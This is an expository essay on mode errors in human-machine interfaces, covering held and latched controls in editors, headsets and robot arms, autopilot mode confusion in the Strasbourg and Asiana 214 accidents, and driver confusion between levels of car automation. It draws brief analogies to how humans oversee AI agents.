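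*Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching* (Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2016) asked six able-bodied people to use such an arm to dial 911, pour water from a pitcher and unscrew a jar. Participants spent 17.4% of their time changing modes. The average switch took between about 1 and 3.2 seconds, depending on the pair of modes. The slowest was from wrist to fingers, which required pressing two buttons at exactly the same moment. Participants did not get significantly faster at switching over about half an hour and more than 100 switches, although a study of six people could easily miss a small improvement.

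The 17.4% is probably an overestimate of the time spent on switching itself. Herlant and colleagues counted all the time the joystick was still before and after a mode change, and people may have spent some of it planning the next movement. The subtraction method would normally remove this planning time, but it needs a version of the task without switches, and nobody can pour water with this joystick in a single mode.

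People also change their plans to avoid switching. In a second study, Herlant and colleagues had 15 people steer a simulated robot across a map with two arrow keys. The keys moved it either vertically or horizontally, and the space bar switched between the two. On one map, the shortest route ran through a diagonal tunnel that required frequent switches. Nearly everyone took the tunnel when switching was instantaneous. When each switch brought a delay of one second, some went the long way round. Only five people used this map, but a simple model that minimises total time predicts the same behaviour:

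route time = (number of key presses × time per press) + (number of switches × time per switch)

In an invented example, suppose the tunnel takes 20 presses and 8 switches, the way round takes 32 presses and 2 switches, and each press takes 0.2 seconds. If a switch takes 0.1 seconds, the tunnel takes 4.8 seconds and the way round 6.6. If a switch takes one second, the tunnel takes 12 seconds and the way round 8.4. Across the three maps in the study, participants were in the best mode, according to the model, 73% to 93% of the time.

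This may be more relevant to AI oversight than the switching times. If stepping in to control single actions is slow or awkward, an overseer might keep watching from a distance for longer than she should. She could do this while knowing exactly which mode the agent is in, so it would not be a mode error. The robot study makes this plausible, but its participants were choosing a route, not deciding whether a machine needed correction.

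Herlant and colleagues then had the simulated robot switch modes automatically at the points the model identified. The 13 participants preferred this to switching manually, although they finished no faster. Many were startled the first time, because nobody had told them which trials would include automatic switching. *LAMS* (Tao, 2025) used a language model to choose the modes during longer and more complex tasks. In a study with 10 participants, the system reduced manual switches, and people preferred it to the alternatives.

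Users still have to remember which mode the arm is in, even if they switch modes manually less often. Herlant and colleagues interviewed three people who used a Kinova arm every day at home. All three had difficulty changing modes, and users said that remembering the current mode took a lot of concentration. Kinova employees said that forgetting it could be "a real nightmare". The joystick showed the mode only as a pattern of four small lights, and the company was working on a screen that would make the mode easier to see.

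## Indicators, held controls and latched controls

The usual advice for a device like the Kinova arm is to show the mode more clearly. In 1992 Sellen and colleagues compared a very conspicuous indicator with a pedal that people had to keep pressed to stay in the mode. Both reduced mode errors, and the pedal reduced them more. In 2026 Bashar and colleagues found that people in a headset made more mode errors with gestures they had to hold than with commands that latched, which looks like the opposite result. The results are compatible because the two studies exposed people to different ways of getting the mode wrong.

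### A pedal and a pink screen

Twelve experienced vi users and twelve people who had never used vi took part in the first pedal experiment. They inserted "errorerror" after each of the 75 capitalised words in a text of about 190 words. They switched modes either with vi's usual keys or with an electric piano pedal, which they held down while typing. Everyone used both controls, each with and without the whole screen turning from white to dark pink during insertion.

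Frequent interruptions made it easy to lose track of the mode. Every three to six seconds, a second computer beeped and showed a digit above six numbered buttons arranged in random order. Participants had to click the matching button with a mouse and then go back to editing, and the beeps came faster until they responded. Most offices have fewer interruptions, but these tested people's memory of the mode, which the touchscreen and headset experiments hardly did.

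Both remedies significantly reduced mode errors for experts and novices. Sellen and colleagues estimated that the choice between pedal and keyboard accounted for 11.0% to 15.6% of the variation in errors, and the colour of the screen for 4.1% to 4.8%, depending on how they counted errors. They warn against reading too much into this ratio of roughly three to one, because it depends on the particular pedal and colour change they tested. A flashing screen might have worked better than a pink one, though it might also have distracted people. But an entirely pink screen is already much harder to miss than a different cursor shape or a word in the corner, so ordinary indicators may well do worse.

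The pink screen helped experts when they used the keyboard but made no difference when they used the pedal. The more cautious novices benefited from the colour with either control. Eleven of the twelve experts were touch typists and could watch the screen while they typed, but people can look at a screen without paying attention to its colour.

The pedal also shortened the time between clicking the numbered button and taking the next action in the editor, while the pink screen did not. Sellen and colleagues interpret this as less time spent working out the mode. They argue that the physical actions were the same in every condition, but with the keyboard the next action was always a keystroke, which may have required bringing a hand back from the mouse, and with the pedal it was sometimes a foot movement. In their second experiment, a difference of similar size was not statistically significant.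 The evidence that the pedal prevented errors is therefore stronger than the evidence that it saved mental effort.

Participants, including experts with years of practice on the keys, finished the whole task faster with the pedal. But the experts were divided about which they would want for daily work. Of the eleven who gave usable rankings, five preferred the pedal, five preferred the keyboard, and one preferred whichever system had the pink screen. Eight of the eleven novices preferred the pedal. Some people expected their foot to get tired eventually, but nobody said that it had.

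### Five dimensions of feedback

An indicator and a held control both give feedback about the mode, and Sellen and colleagues describe such feedback along five dimensions. These are the sense that receives it, whether it is available before the user acts, whether it lasts as long as the mode does, how easily the user can ignore it, and whether the user or the system maintains it. The table applies them to four examples:

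| Feedback | Sense | Available before acting | Lasts throughout the mode | Easy to ignore | Maintained by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pink screen | sight | yes | yes | yes | system |
| Held pedal | touch and muscle tension | yes | yes | no | user |
| Sound on each keystroke | hearing | no | no | no | system |
| Continuous tone | hearing | yes | yes | no | system |

In Monk's 1986 experiment, keystroke sounds that indicated the mode cut mode errors by a third. Monk favoured sound because people don't always look at the display while they work. With each correct keystroke, the user hears the current mode before pressing the next key. Sellen and colleagues proposed, but did not test, a continuous tone that would let people hear the mode before they touched a key.

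Sound has also helped with tool palettes, the rows of icons in drawing programs that show which tool is active. The palette is often far from where the user is looking. In *The design and evaluation of a sonically-enhanced tool palette*, Brewster and Clarke added short sounds that identified the current tool and signalled when it changed. With the sounds, participants did significantly fewer tasks with the wrong tool.

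The pedal and the pink screen differ on three of the five dimensions, so the first experiment could not show which difference mattered. The pedal may also have helped because it left the fingers free for typing, or because it didn't compete with the text for the user's eyes. Sellen and colleagues suspected that it helped mainly because users had to keep the mode on by their own effort, and they designed a second experiment to test this.

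### A pedal that latches

Fifteen experienced vi users did the same editing task, with the same interruptions and no pink screen. They used the keyboard, the held pedal and a latching pedal, which started insertion with one press and ended it with another. People made significantly more mode errors with the latching pedal than with the held one and took longer to finish, so using a foot does not alone explain the held pedal's benefit.

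Whether the latching pedal was any better than the keyboard depends on how one counts errors. The strict count leaves out extra presses of Escape by people who were already in command mode, while the liberal count includes them:

| Comparison | Strict count | Liberal count |
|---|---|---|
| Held pedal and latching pedal | fewer errors with the held pedal | fewer errors with the held pedal |
| Held pedal and keyboard | fewer errors with the held pedal | fewer errors with the held pedal |
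| Latching pedal and keyboard | no significant difference | fewer errors with the latching pedal |

The liberal count adds errors only to the keyboard's total, because only the keyboard had a key that people could safely press to make sure of the mode. Sellen and colleagues had predicted that the latching pedal would do no better than the keyboard, and they preferred the count that matched this prediction. They had good reasons, since experts made nearly all the extra presses, often just after an interruption. But the lack of a significant difference among 15 people does not show that the latching pedal and the keyboard are equally good.

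The strict count is the better measure of harm, because pressing Escape to make sure of the mode doesn't damage the text. But it misses the uncertainty that may well have prompted the keypress. A control could therefore have a low strict error rate because people always know the mode, or because they have learned an easy precaution for when they don't. In the second case, errors would rise on a device where the precaution didn't work.

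Eleven of the 15 participants liked the held pedal best. Their most common complaint was that the latching pedal was very tiring, even though it needs only a brief press. People often kept a foot hovering above it, ready for the next switch, whereas they could rest a foot on the held pedal.

The held pedal required continuous effort and gave a continuous sensation, while the latching pedal did neither, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effort or the sensation helped. Sellen and colleagues suggest testing this by having a machine press on the user's arm for as long as a mode lasts. If that worked as well as the held pedal, the sensation alone would be enough.

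### Held pinches in a headset

In the experiment by Bashar and colleagues, participants saw a grid of 50 spheres and had to select the 6, 8 or 10 orange ones as a group. They looked at each sphere and confirmed the choice by keeping their gaze on it, pinching with their dominant hand or speaking. Before choosing a group, they had to turn on multiple selection, using either their other hand or their voice:

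| Technique | How the mode stays on | What happens if the hold fails |
|---|---|---|
| Full pinch | thumb and index finger stay together | the trial ends a quarter of a second later, even if targets remain |
| Half-pinch | thumb and index finger stay 2 to 7 centimetres apart | the system returns to single selection, and the next choice clears the group |
| Double pinch | by itself, until another double pinch | there is no hold to fail |
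| Voice | by itself, until another spoken command | there is no hold to fail |

The held pinches were quicker to switch on, but both led to significantly more mode errors than either latched technique. The half-pinch led to the most, and participants rated it the most tiring. One complained, "I was watching my fingers instead of the objects". Seventeen of the 30 participants liked the double pinch best, and 12 preferred voice.

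Bashar and colleagues counted two kinds of event as mode errors and reported a single total for both. In one, the participant tried to select several objects without having turned on multiple selection, which resembles typing "llll" in vi. In the other, the system returned to single selection while the participant was still choosing the group, which could happen because the fingers drifted too far apart or the cameras lost track of the hand.

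A dropped half-pinch can still lead to a mode error in the sense used for vi. The participant believes that multiple selection is on, chooses another sphere and loses the group. A steadier hand or a better camera might have prevented the error, but a better memory for modes would not have, because the participant had turned the mode on, meant to keep it on and had no reason to think it had ended.

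Dropped holds explain the full pinch's mode errors less well. Letting go of a full pinch ended the trial instead of returning to single selection, so most drops should have counted as missed targets, not mode errors. But the full pinch produced more mode errors than the latched techniques. Perhaps some participants chose their first sphere before the system registered the pinch. The published total doesn't show whether this happened, because it combines failures to enter the mode with failures to keep it.

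### Why the two results differ

Bashar and colleagues counted the most damaging failures of the half-pinch, whereas Sellen and colleagues, in their pedal experiments, left synchronisation errors, in which the typist merely mistimed the pedal, out of both the strict and the liberal counts. The second experiment had 18 of these errors with the held pedal and two with the latching one. Leaving them out makes sense for a study of memory, but it excluded a kind of error that held controls are especially likely to cause. Including them would have added just over one error per person to the held pedal's total.

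The headset participants also had few chances to forget the mode. Nobody interrupted them, they needed to enter and leave multiple selection only once per trial, and a coloured label always showed which mode was active. When they used the half-pinch and selected by pinching, a trial with six targets took about seven seconds. Latching was therefore unlikely to cause the errors found in the pedal experiments. The study provides good evidence about the drawbacks of holding a pose in mid-air, but little evidence about whether holding helps people remember the mode.

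Holding was also physically harder in the headset, because one hand's pinch can interfere with the other's, whereas a foot on a pedal does not interfere with typing. Some participants accidentally let go of the full pinch when they pinched with their dominant hand to choose a sphere.

Losing the half-pinch was costly because it could undo work that the participant had already done correctly. Suppose, as an invented example, that every selection has a 5% chance of ending in a dropped hold that forces the participant to start the group again. The average number of selections needed to complete a group of n objects is then:

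selections needed = ((1/0.95)ⁿ − 1) / 0.05

This gives 7.2 selections for six objects and 13.4 for ten. If a dropped hold lost only the current object, the figures would be 6.3 and 10.5. When a single failure wipes out everything, the extra work grows much faster than the number of objects. Bashar and colleagues did find that completion times rose most steeply with the half-pinch as the number of targets increased. Participants who forgot to turn on a latched mode lost much less work, because they saw the first sphere become unselected when they chose the second.

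*PinchCatcher* (Kim, Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues, 2025) introduced the half-pinch, used it for groups of two to six objects, and had fewer errors. Bashar and colleagues report that about 2% of selections in that study were wrong or missing when people confirmed each choice with a pinch, compared with 7.1% for the same combination in their own study. Their study had larger groups and gave the half-pinch to the other hand. Its participants also worked faster, selecting six objects in 7.3 seconds, compared with about 9 in *PinchCatcher*. Any of these differences could have raised the error rate.

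### When a held control is worth using

The two results fit together if one separates two ways of being wrong about the mode. A person may have forgotten it, or the hold may have slipped without their noticing. Let f₁ be the chance of having forgotten with a latched control, f₂ the same chance with a held control, and s the chance of an unnoticed slip. When all three are small, the held control leads to fewer false beliefs if:

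f₂ + s < f₁

In the pedal experiments, interruptions made f₁ large and a firm pedal kept s small. In the headset, f₁ was probably small and s was large, at least for the half-pinch. A held control can also prevent errors and still waste more time, if slips take longer to repair than forgetting does. As an invented example, suppose f₁ is 5%, f₂ is 1% and s is 2%, and that forgetting takes two seconds to repair but a slip takes 15. The held control then leaves people wrong about the mode 3% of the time instead of 5%, but repairs take an average of 0.32 seconds per action instead of 0.10.

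In *The Springboard*, Hinckley, Guimbretiere and colleagues (2006) asked 16 people to circle dots on a tablet with a pen, a highlighter, a lasso and an eraser. A latched tool stayed active until the participant chose another from a menu, while a held tool stayed active only as long as they kept a button pressed with the other hand. Both held versions were faster overall than the latched one, partly because releasing the button returned people to the pen without another visit to the menu. However, participants made some kind of mistake, including needless steps, in 12.2% of trials with the original held version and 10.2% with the latched one, but the difference was not significant. Icons and a special cursor showed the current tool, so participants again had little to remember.

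Some people in the pilot tests let go of the button after choosing a tool but before using it, and drew in ink by mistake. They found this hard to avoid even after a lot of practice. Hinckley and colleagues therefore added a version in which a tool stayed active for one use after an early release. It reduced errors from 17.7% to 11.5% on tasks where people alternated between the pen and other tools. But the overall error rate fell only from 12.2% to 11.2%, which implies that errors rose from 6.8% to about 10.9% on tasks where people used one tool three times in a row, possibly because of the change.

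A held control need not be tiring. *StylusPort* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had 18 people wearing headsets switch between drawing and moving to another place in the virtual scene. They could either press a latching button on the pen or turn the pen round, which held the mode for as long as the pen stayed reversed. Turning the pen made switching faster, although total task time was similar. The user has to hold the pen anyway, so keeping it reversed takes little extra effort, and its position in the hand constantly indicates the mode.

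Held controls differ greatly in quality, including the reliability of the hold, so the success of one does not guarantee the success of another. In their headset study, Surale and colleagues tested only held techniques, partly because of the pedal experiments. Failures to leave the mode were significantly less common with a controller button than with a fist made by either hand. Participants also rated the button as less tiring than an open palm with the drawing hand.

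Even a well-designed held control suits only short periods. Sellen and colleagues recommend held modes for frequent, temporary departures from a main task, such as typing a capital letter or dragging an icon. By analogy, an overseer might hold a key during a brief intervention in an AI agent's work, but could not reasonably hold one for an hour while the agent works alone.

The safety of a held control also depends on which mode the system returns to when the user lets go. In the experiment, releasing the pedal put the editor in command mode, where letters are commands. This was fairly safe because the cut-down vi had few commands, but in the full editor some of those letters could delete text. It is safer to make people hold the control for the mode that can do more damage, so that a slip interrupts the work but doesn't start anything dangerous. Safety switches on industrial robots work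 this way, stopping the robot when the operator lets go.

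## Automation that changes mode by itself

In vi, the mode changes only when the user presses a key. An airliner's autopilot can also change modes when a sensor reading reaches a set value, when the aircraft nears a safety limit, or when it reaches a point in instructions that the pilots entered an hour earlier. These are indirect mode changes because the pilots gave no command for them, so a pilot can end up in the wrong mode without touching anything.

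The table of vi's keys needs two additions to describe automation that changes mode by itself. The first is a rule, T(m, x, s), that gives the next mode when the system is in mode m, receives input x and senses situation s. In vi, the next mode doesn't depend on s. On a Boeing 737-300, if the pilots choose a rate of climb too steep to keep a safe airspeed, the autopilot switches from Vertical Speed mode to Level Change mode, which protects the airspeed and gives up the chosen rate. To predict this change, a pilot has to know the current mode, the rule and the airspeed. Engineers can write such rules down exactly, so software can search them for surprising changes before anyone flies the aircraft.

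The second addition is to treat doing nothing as an input. If pilots do nothing while an automatic throttle is controlling speed, the aircraft stays at the speed they set, but once the throttle has stopped controlling speed, the aircraft may slow down until it can no longer fly. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, call a failure to intervene an error of omission and a wrong input an error of commission. Either can be a mode error. A driver who leaves the braking to a driver-assistance system that has switched itself off makes an error of omission. So does someone who waits for an AI agent's permission prompt after a mode change has stopped the agent from asking.

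Errors of omission may be harder to catch than a stray "llll", because a pilot who is waiting for the autopilot to act has no keystroke to check.

The two kinds of error can also occur together. In 1990 an Airbus A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore, India, after entering a mode called open descent, in which the engines idle and the aircraft keeps its speed by descending. Pilots could enter this mode in at least three ways. Two involved pulling a knob, and the third was to select a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude selected earlier. Sarter and Woods believe that the pilot did this without realising how close the aircraft was to the earlier altitude, and so did not expect the mode to change. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late for the engines to speed up from idle and prevent the crash. On this account, selecting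 the altitude was an error of commission, and leaving the engines at idle was an error of omission.

### What pilots know about the modes

Sarter and Woods studied how pilots use the flight management system, a computer that can fly a whole route once the pilots have entered it. They sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline, and 135 (15%) replied. The pilots described 28 surprises caused by mode changes they had not commanded, most often the switch from Vertical Speed to Level Change. Another 38 reports concerned how the system planned climbs and descents, including nine in which the aircraft did not begin descending at the planned point. These counts are weak evidence of how common such surprises are, because few pilots replied and the questionnaire asked specifically for surprises.

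The researchers then built a simulated flight around the problems that pilots had reported. Twenty pilots flew for about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with an instructor acting as copilot and air traffic controller. Fourteen had flown highly automated aircraft for an average of about 1,000 hours, and six were finishing their training on the 737-300. Fewer than six of the 20 had any trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route. They did much worse on questions about unusual situations and about what the system would do next:

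| Question | Correct answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| How would you abandon a takeoff at 40 knots with the automatic throttle on? | 4 |
| Which two main mode labels will appear during takeoff? | 5 |
| At what height does the mode for abandoning a landing become available? | 5 |
| What are the three ways to leave approach mode once the aircraft is lined up to land? | 3 |

Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the levers forward again if a pilot pulls them back, so to stop, the pilot must also disconnect it. Sixteen pilots left out that step. One of the four who included it thought it was standard procedure and didn't know what would happen otherwise. Leaving approach mode could be just as important if a controller ordered a sudden turn to avoid another aircraft, but 14 pilots suggested at least one method that would not have worked.

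These scores measure knowledge more than moment-to-moment awareness. Someone who can't say when a mode becomes available might still notice its label when it appears. The researchers also chose situations they expected to be difficult, so the scores don't show how often pilots get into trouble on ordinary flights. But the results suggest that pilots can operate a system successfully for years without understanding what it would do in an emergency.

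Pilots also made errors of omission during the flight. Eleven times, they entered a new target, such as an altitude, but did not switch on a mode that would make the aircraft follow it. Five of the six trainees made nine of these errors, and two of the 14 experienced pilots made one each. The keypad for entering many of the targets was some distance from the mode buttons, which may have made the second step easier to forget. Experience helped with this everyday task, but experienced pilots did much better than trainees on only three others.

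Woods and Sarter later combined these results with other studies and accident reports in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (1998). They concluded that surprises are most likely when three conditions coincide: the system acts when no one has just given it an instruction, its users do not fully understand how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. In the notation above, the mode changes when x is nothing, the pilot does not fully know T, and the displays make m hard to follow.

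### Where pilots look

The autopilot's current modes appear as short labels at the top of the primary flight display, the screen that also shows the aircraft's speed, altitude and attitude. To test how well pilots monitor these labels, Sarter, Randall Mumaw of Boeing and the psychologist Christopher Wickens recorded the eye movements of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots on a simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles (Mumaw, 2000, *What's it doing now?*). The pilots spent 31% of their time looking at the display as a whole but only 2.5% looking at the mode labels (Sarter, 2024, *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*).

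Even 2.5% of the time allows frequent checks of the labels, because checking a familiar word is quick. On a one-hour flight, 2.5% of the time is 90 seconds. An average glance at the labels lasted 0.4 seconds, so 90 seconds would allow about 225 glances, or one every 16 seconds if the pilot spaced them evenly.

On three occasions, the experimenters replaced a mode label with one that made no sense at that point in the flight, while the aircraft continued to behave normally. Each time, between 10 and 12 of the 20 pilots looked at the label, but only one pilot, on one occasion, noticed that it was wrong. The others may have seen little reason to worry while the aircraft was flying as they expected, but that is also when a label could give them an early warning.

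Sarter also reviews a 2006 experiment by Björklund and colleagues, in which 12 professional pilots flew a simulated Boeing 737 from Amsterdam to London. The mode changed 418 times, or about 35 times per flight. Pilots looked at the new label within 10 seconds for 47% of the changes, after 10 to 20 seconds for 13%, and never for 40%. They were about as likely to check a change they had made themselves as one the system had made.

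The pilot who was flying checked 56% of the changes, and the pilot who was monitoring checked 65%. These figures average about 60%, so the 40% seems to be how often an individual pilot missed a change. The two pilots together would have missed fewer, since one sometimes looked when the other did not.

Other experiments give different estimates of how much attention the labels receive. Dill and Young (2015) found that at least one pilot in a crew was looking at them about 12% of the time. Their crews flew approaches to land, often with unexpected events, whereas the 747 pilots flew a whole route. Monitoring probably varies too much between situations for one percentage to describe it.

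Eye movements are also an imperfect measure of awareness. In *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, Mumaw and Billman note that people can look at an indication without understanding it, and can know about something without looking at it directly. A pilot might work out from the altitude reading alone that the autopilot has levelled off. Some of the changes that pilots did not check in the 737 experiment may therefore not have surprised them.

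Pilots tend to watch the aircraft's behaviour more than the mode labels. Woods and Sarter found that crews usually discover a misunderstanding when the aircraft does something unexpected, such as flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off. Relying on the aircraft's behaviour works well at high altitude, where there is plenty of time to correct the problem, but near the ground the first obvious sign may come too late to do so.

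### Strasbourg, 1992

On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 flew into high ground on its approach to Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The most likely explanation is that the crew meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was set to descend at 3,300 feet per minute.

The A320 used the same knob and window for both instructions, and a push-button switched between them. The same two digits could therefore mean very different things:

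| Mode | Digits in the window | Label beside them | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight path angle | minus sign, 3, 3 | FPA | descends at 3.3 degrees |
| Vertical speed | minus sign, 3, 3 | VS | descends at 3,300 feet per minute |

At a ground speed of 150 knots, for example, an aircraft descending at 3.3 degrees loses about 880 feet per minute. The crew had about 47 seconds to notice the problem. In that time, an aircraft descending at 3,300 feet per minute loses nearly 2,600 feet, compared with about 690 feet on the intended path.

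The correct mode was shown beside the digits and at the top of the primary flight display. However, the captain may have been relying mainly on a head-up display (a glass screen in front of the windscreen), which showed no mode labels. The aircraft also had no ground-proximity warning system. *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 1995) describes two earlier incidents in which crews confused the same two modes, at Gatwick in 1988 and San Diego in 1990. Both crews recovered, and at Gatwick a ground-proximity warning alerted them.

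Nobody knows for certain what the Strasbourg crew believed. The French commission of inquiry thought they had probably confused the modes or selected the wrong value, but it could not rule out a fault in the control panel. It also criticised how the two pilots communicated and checked each other. The Strasbourg crash was therefore probably a mode error. The autopilot seems to have stayed in a mode that the crew had failed to change, so this was probably not an indirect mode change.

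Johnson and Pritchett recreated the error in a simulator with 12 airline pilots, none of whom had flown an A320. The pilots thought they were testing a new way to land in poor visibility. On the fourth approach, an experimenter acting as copilot selected vertical speed instead of the angle that the pilot had asked for, which made the aircraft descend at 3,200 feet per minute:

| Response | Pilots |
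|---|---|
| Noticed almost immediately | 1 |
| Took control after losing about 1,500 feet | 1 |
| Took control after losing about 2,800 feet, roughly 500 feet above the ground | 6 |
| Never took control | 4 |

The steep descent worried all 12 pilots, but only the first realized that the autopilot was in the wrong mode before the simulation ended. Some of the others asked for air brakes or a slightly shallower angle, still believing that the autopilot was following an angle. One saw the high rate of descent and assumed that it was normal for that mode. Only two pilots noticed the mode labels, both after they had acted.

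The experiment shows how people can keep a false belief about the mode despite clear evidence that something is wrong. Unwanted letters in vi are hard to explain except as a mode error, but a steep descent could have several causes, and a pilot who is unsure how a mode normally behaves may assume the descent is normal. Trained A320 crews would probably have done better, though, because they know the system and have a real copilot to help.

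### Asiana 214, 2013

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three passengers died. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2014 report, the automatic throttle had stopped controlling the aircraft's speed, and none of the pilots in the cockpit had noticed.

The aircraft was too high as it approached the airport. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected a mode called flight level change. But the altitude set on the control panel was above the aircraft, so the autopilot began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. With flight level change selected, this put the automatic throttle into a mode called HOLD, in which it left the levers where they were.

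The pilot believed that the automatic throttle would still maintain the selected speed. The primary flight displays showed its actual mode, HOLD, and the falling airspeed. The crew's target was 137 knots, but the aircraft slowed to little more than 100. At about 200 feet, the crew recognised that they were low and slow, but they did not begin to abandon the landing until they were below 100 feet.

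This was an indirect mode change, even though the pilot triggered it. He pulled the levers to stop the climb, and this switched off speed control as a side effect. From then on, leaving the throttle alone was an error of omission.

Besides the mode error, the Board's statement of the probable cause included the crew's poor management of the descent, their failure to monitor airspeed and their delay in abandoning the landing. It also listed contributing factors, including the complexity of the automatic systems, inadequate descriptions of them in Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training, and fatigue.

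The mode error helps explain why the pilot thought the automatic throttle would control the speed. It doesn't fully explain why nobody acted on the airspeed reading, which would have revealed the problem even to someone who knew nothing about HOLD. Confidence in the automatic throttle may have made the crew less likely to check the airspeed, but the other factors the Board identified could have had the same effect.

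### Does "loss of mode awareness" explain anything?

Critics object that attributing an accident to the crew's loss of mode awareness may only restate what happened. If the evidence for the loss is that the crew failed to respond to a mode change, the loss cannot also explain that failure. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued similarly in *Human factors and folk models* (2004) that researchers often replace one broad label with another instead of breaking the first down into things they can measure, which makes their explanations very hard to disprove.

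Some researchers who study mode awareness share this concern. Sarter and Woods call the broader term "situation awareness" just a label for a variety of mental processes, and they recommend studying those processes instead of looking for a better definition. In *Behind Human Error* (1994), Woods, Johannesen and colleagues argue that investigators should start from an error and ask what produced it. They also warn that knowing the outcome biases people's judgement of earlier decisions. Once an investigator knows that the aircraft crashed, the label HOLD looks much more important than it did among the other information in the cockpit.

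Experiments can avoid the circular argument because the researchers know what the mode is and can test awareness separately from the outcome. They have found at least four different problems that someone might call a loss of mode awareness:

| Problem | Evidence | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot did not look at the mode label | Pilots never looked at 40% of changes in the 737 experiment | A more noticeable signal |
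| The pilot looked but did not see that the label was wrong | Only one pilot noticed any of the false labels in the 747 experiment | A display that shows what the mode will do |
| The pilot did not know how the mode worked | Only three of 20 pilots knew all the ways to leave approach mode | Training or simpler rules |
| The pilot knew how the mode worked but did not use that knowledge | Three of 20 pilots understood the throttle during takeoff but still gave the wrong procedure | Practice in realistic situations |

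"Loss of mode awareness" is a useful name for this group of problems, but investigators need to know which one occurred before they can choose a remedy. A brighter label, for example, would not help a pilot who does not know what HOLD means. After a fatal accident, the evidence may not show which problem occurred.

Woods and Sarter reject both "human error" and "over-automation" as explanations and instead describe these accidents as breakdowns in coordination between people and machines. This usefully draws attention to training and design as well as the pilot's behaviour. But "breakdown in coordination" can also explain little unless it leads to a specific account of what the pilots knew, what they saw and what the system did.

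### Changes to cockpits and training

After the Strasbourg crash, Airbus modified the A320's control panel to show vertical speeds in four digits, so that 3,300 feet per minute no longer looked like 3.3 degrees. In the earlier model of mode errors, this change lowers w, the chance of being wrong about the mode, but not d, because the same knob still set either a vertical speed or an angle.

Besides clearer labels, Woods and Sarter recommended fewer modes, simpler indirect mode changes, and displays that would show what the automation was about to do. They suggested a side view of the aircraft's planned climb or descent, to complement the map that already showed its route from above. If the planned path ran into a hill or failed to descend, a pilot could see the problem without remembering the rules of each mode. Boeing's 787 now has a display like this.

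There is less evidence about whether new displays prevent mode errors. *Augmented Visualization Cues on Primary Flight Display Facilitating Pilot's Monitoring Performance* (2019) compared a redesigned primary flight display with a traditional one among 20 participants. It found significant differences in pupil size, eye movements and mental demand. These measures of effort and attention don't directly show how often a pilot would misunderstand the mode.

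Training has also changed, though perhaps more slowly. In 2000, Mumaw reported that courses for pilots moving to highly automated aircraft mostly taught how to operate the system and needed to cover more of why and when to use each mode. Boeing was preparing material to fill the gap, beginning with climbs and descents. In late 2005, the US Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) asked a group to write a model automation policy for airlines to help reduce mode confusion. After the Asiana accident, the Safety Board recommended better training on when the 777's automatic throttle does not control speed.

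Pilots now also receive more explicit advice about monitoring. Guidance from the UK's Civil Aviation Authority, discussed in Sarter's 2024 review, tells them to check the mode labels after selecting a change and again after any distraction. The first instruction doesn't cover changes the system makes by itself. Woods and Sarter had already warned that simply telling pilots to watch the labels closely or call out changes is generally ineffective. Sarter's review concludes that much of the official guidance still describes what good monitoring should achieve without explaining how to do it.

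## Switching between watching and direct control in cars and robots

Drivers of partly automated cars have a job much like overseeing an AI agent. They watch a system do most of the work and sometimes have to take over. They also get far less training than airline pilots, and one car may offer several levels of automation, which SAE International, an engineering standards body, numbers:

| Setting | What the car does | What the driver must do |
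|---|---|---|
| Manual | leaves the driving to the driver | steer, control the speed and watch the road |
| Level 2 | steers and controls the speed | watch the road and the system all the time |
| Level 3 | does all the driving while conditions are suitable | take over when the car asks |

Drivers may look away from the road in Level 3, but doing so in Level 2 is dangerous. A driver who confuses the two levels can therefore make a mode error by doing nothing, as pilots can. Moving from watching a car to steering it normally changes the system's mode, unlike moving from watching an AI agent to correcting it.

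### What drivers think the car is handling

Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, had 16 people drive a modified Volvo on a Swedish highway for about 45 minutes. When a participant switched on Level 3, a driver hidden in the back seat took control. The route included four requests to take over in each direction. Participants said what they were thinking as they drove, and the researchers looked for errors in the video and comments:

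| What happened | Times observed | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off Level 2 by accident | 6 | 3 |
| Tried to switch on Level 3 where it was unavailable | 19 | 4 or 15 (the paper gives both) |
| Took their hands off the wheel in Level 2 | 11 | 5 |
| Kept their hands on the wheel in Level 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Were unsure of the mode after taking over from Level 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the last row directly records what drivers believed about the mode. Two of these three drivers had expected the car to return to Level 2, which they had used before Level 3, but it went to manual. A driver who acted on that expectation would rely on a system that was no longer steering. If all 16 drivers received all eight requests, confusion followed 3 of the 128 requests (about 2%), and each was the driver's first request. The true rate could be higher, because a driver who was wrong about the mode but felt sure of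 it would not have reported confusion.

The other rows are harder to interpret. Drivers who accidentally switched off Level 2 did so by pressing the brake or accelerator, which are ordinary driving actions that also changed the mode. They took some time to notice and did not understand why it had happened. Drivers who took their hands off the wheel in Level 2 may have thought they were in Level 3, but Kim and colleagues think they may instead have misunderstood the instructions or been testing the system. In two of the 11 cases, the driver's hands hovered beside the wheel, which looks more like a test.

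Earlier road studies found similar problems. *Is partially automated driving a bad idea* analysed video of people driving a Tesla Model S on the open road. According to Kim and colleagues, some drivers failed to engage its Autopilot properly or misjudged whether it was on, despite what the display showed. They also cite Mica Endsley's 2017 study of driving a Tesla as finding such confusion. In a 2020 study they describe, drivers often discovered that the automation was off when the car failed to slow down, much as pilots notice a mode change from the aircraft's behaviour. Adding a sound to the display did not make drivers notice when they had switched the automation off by accident.

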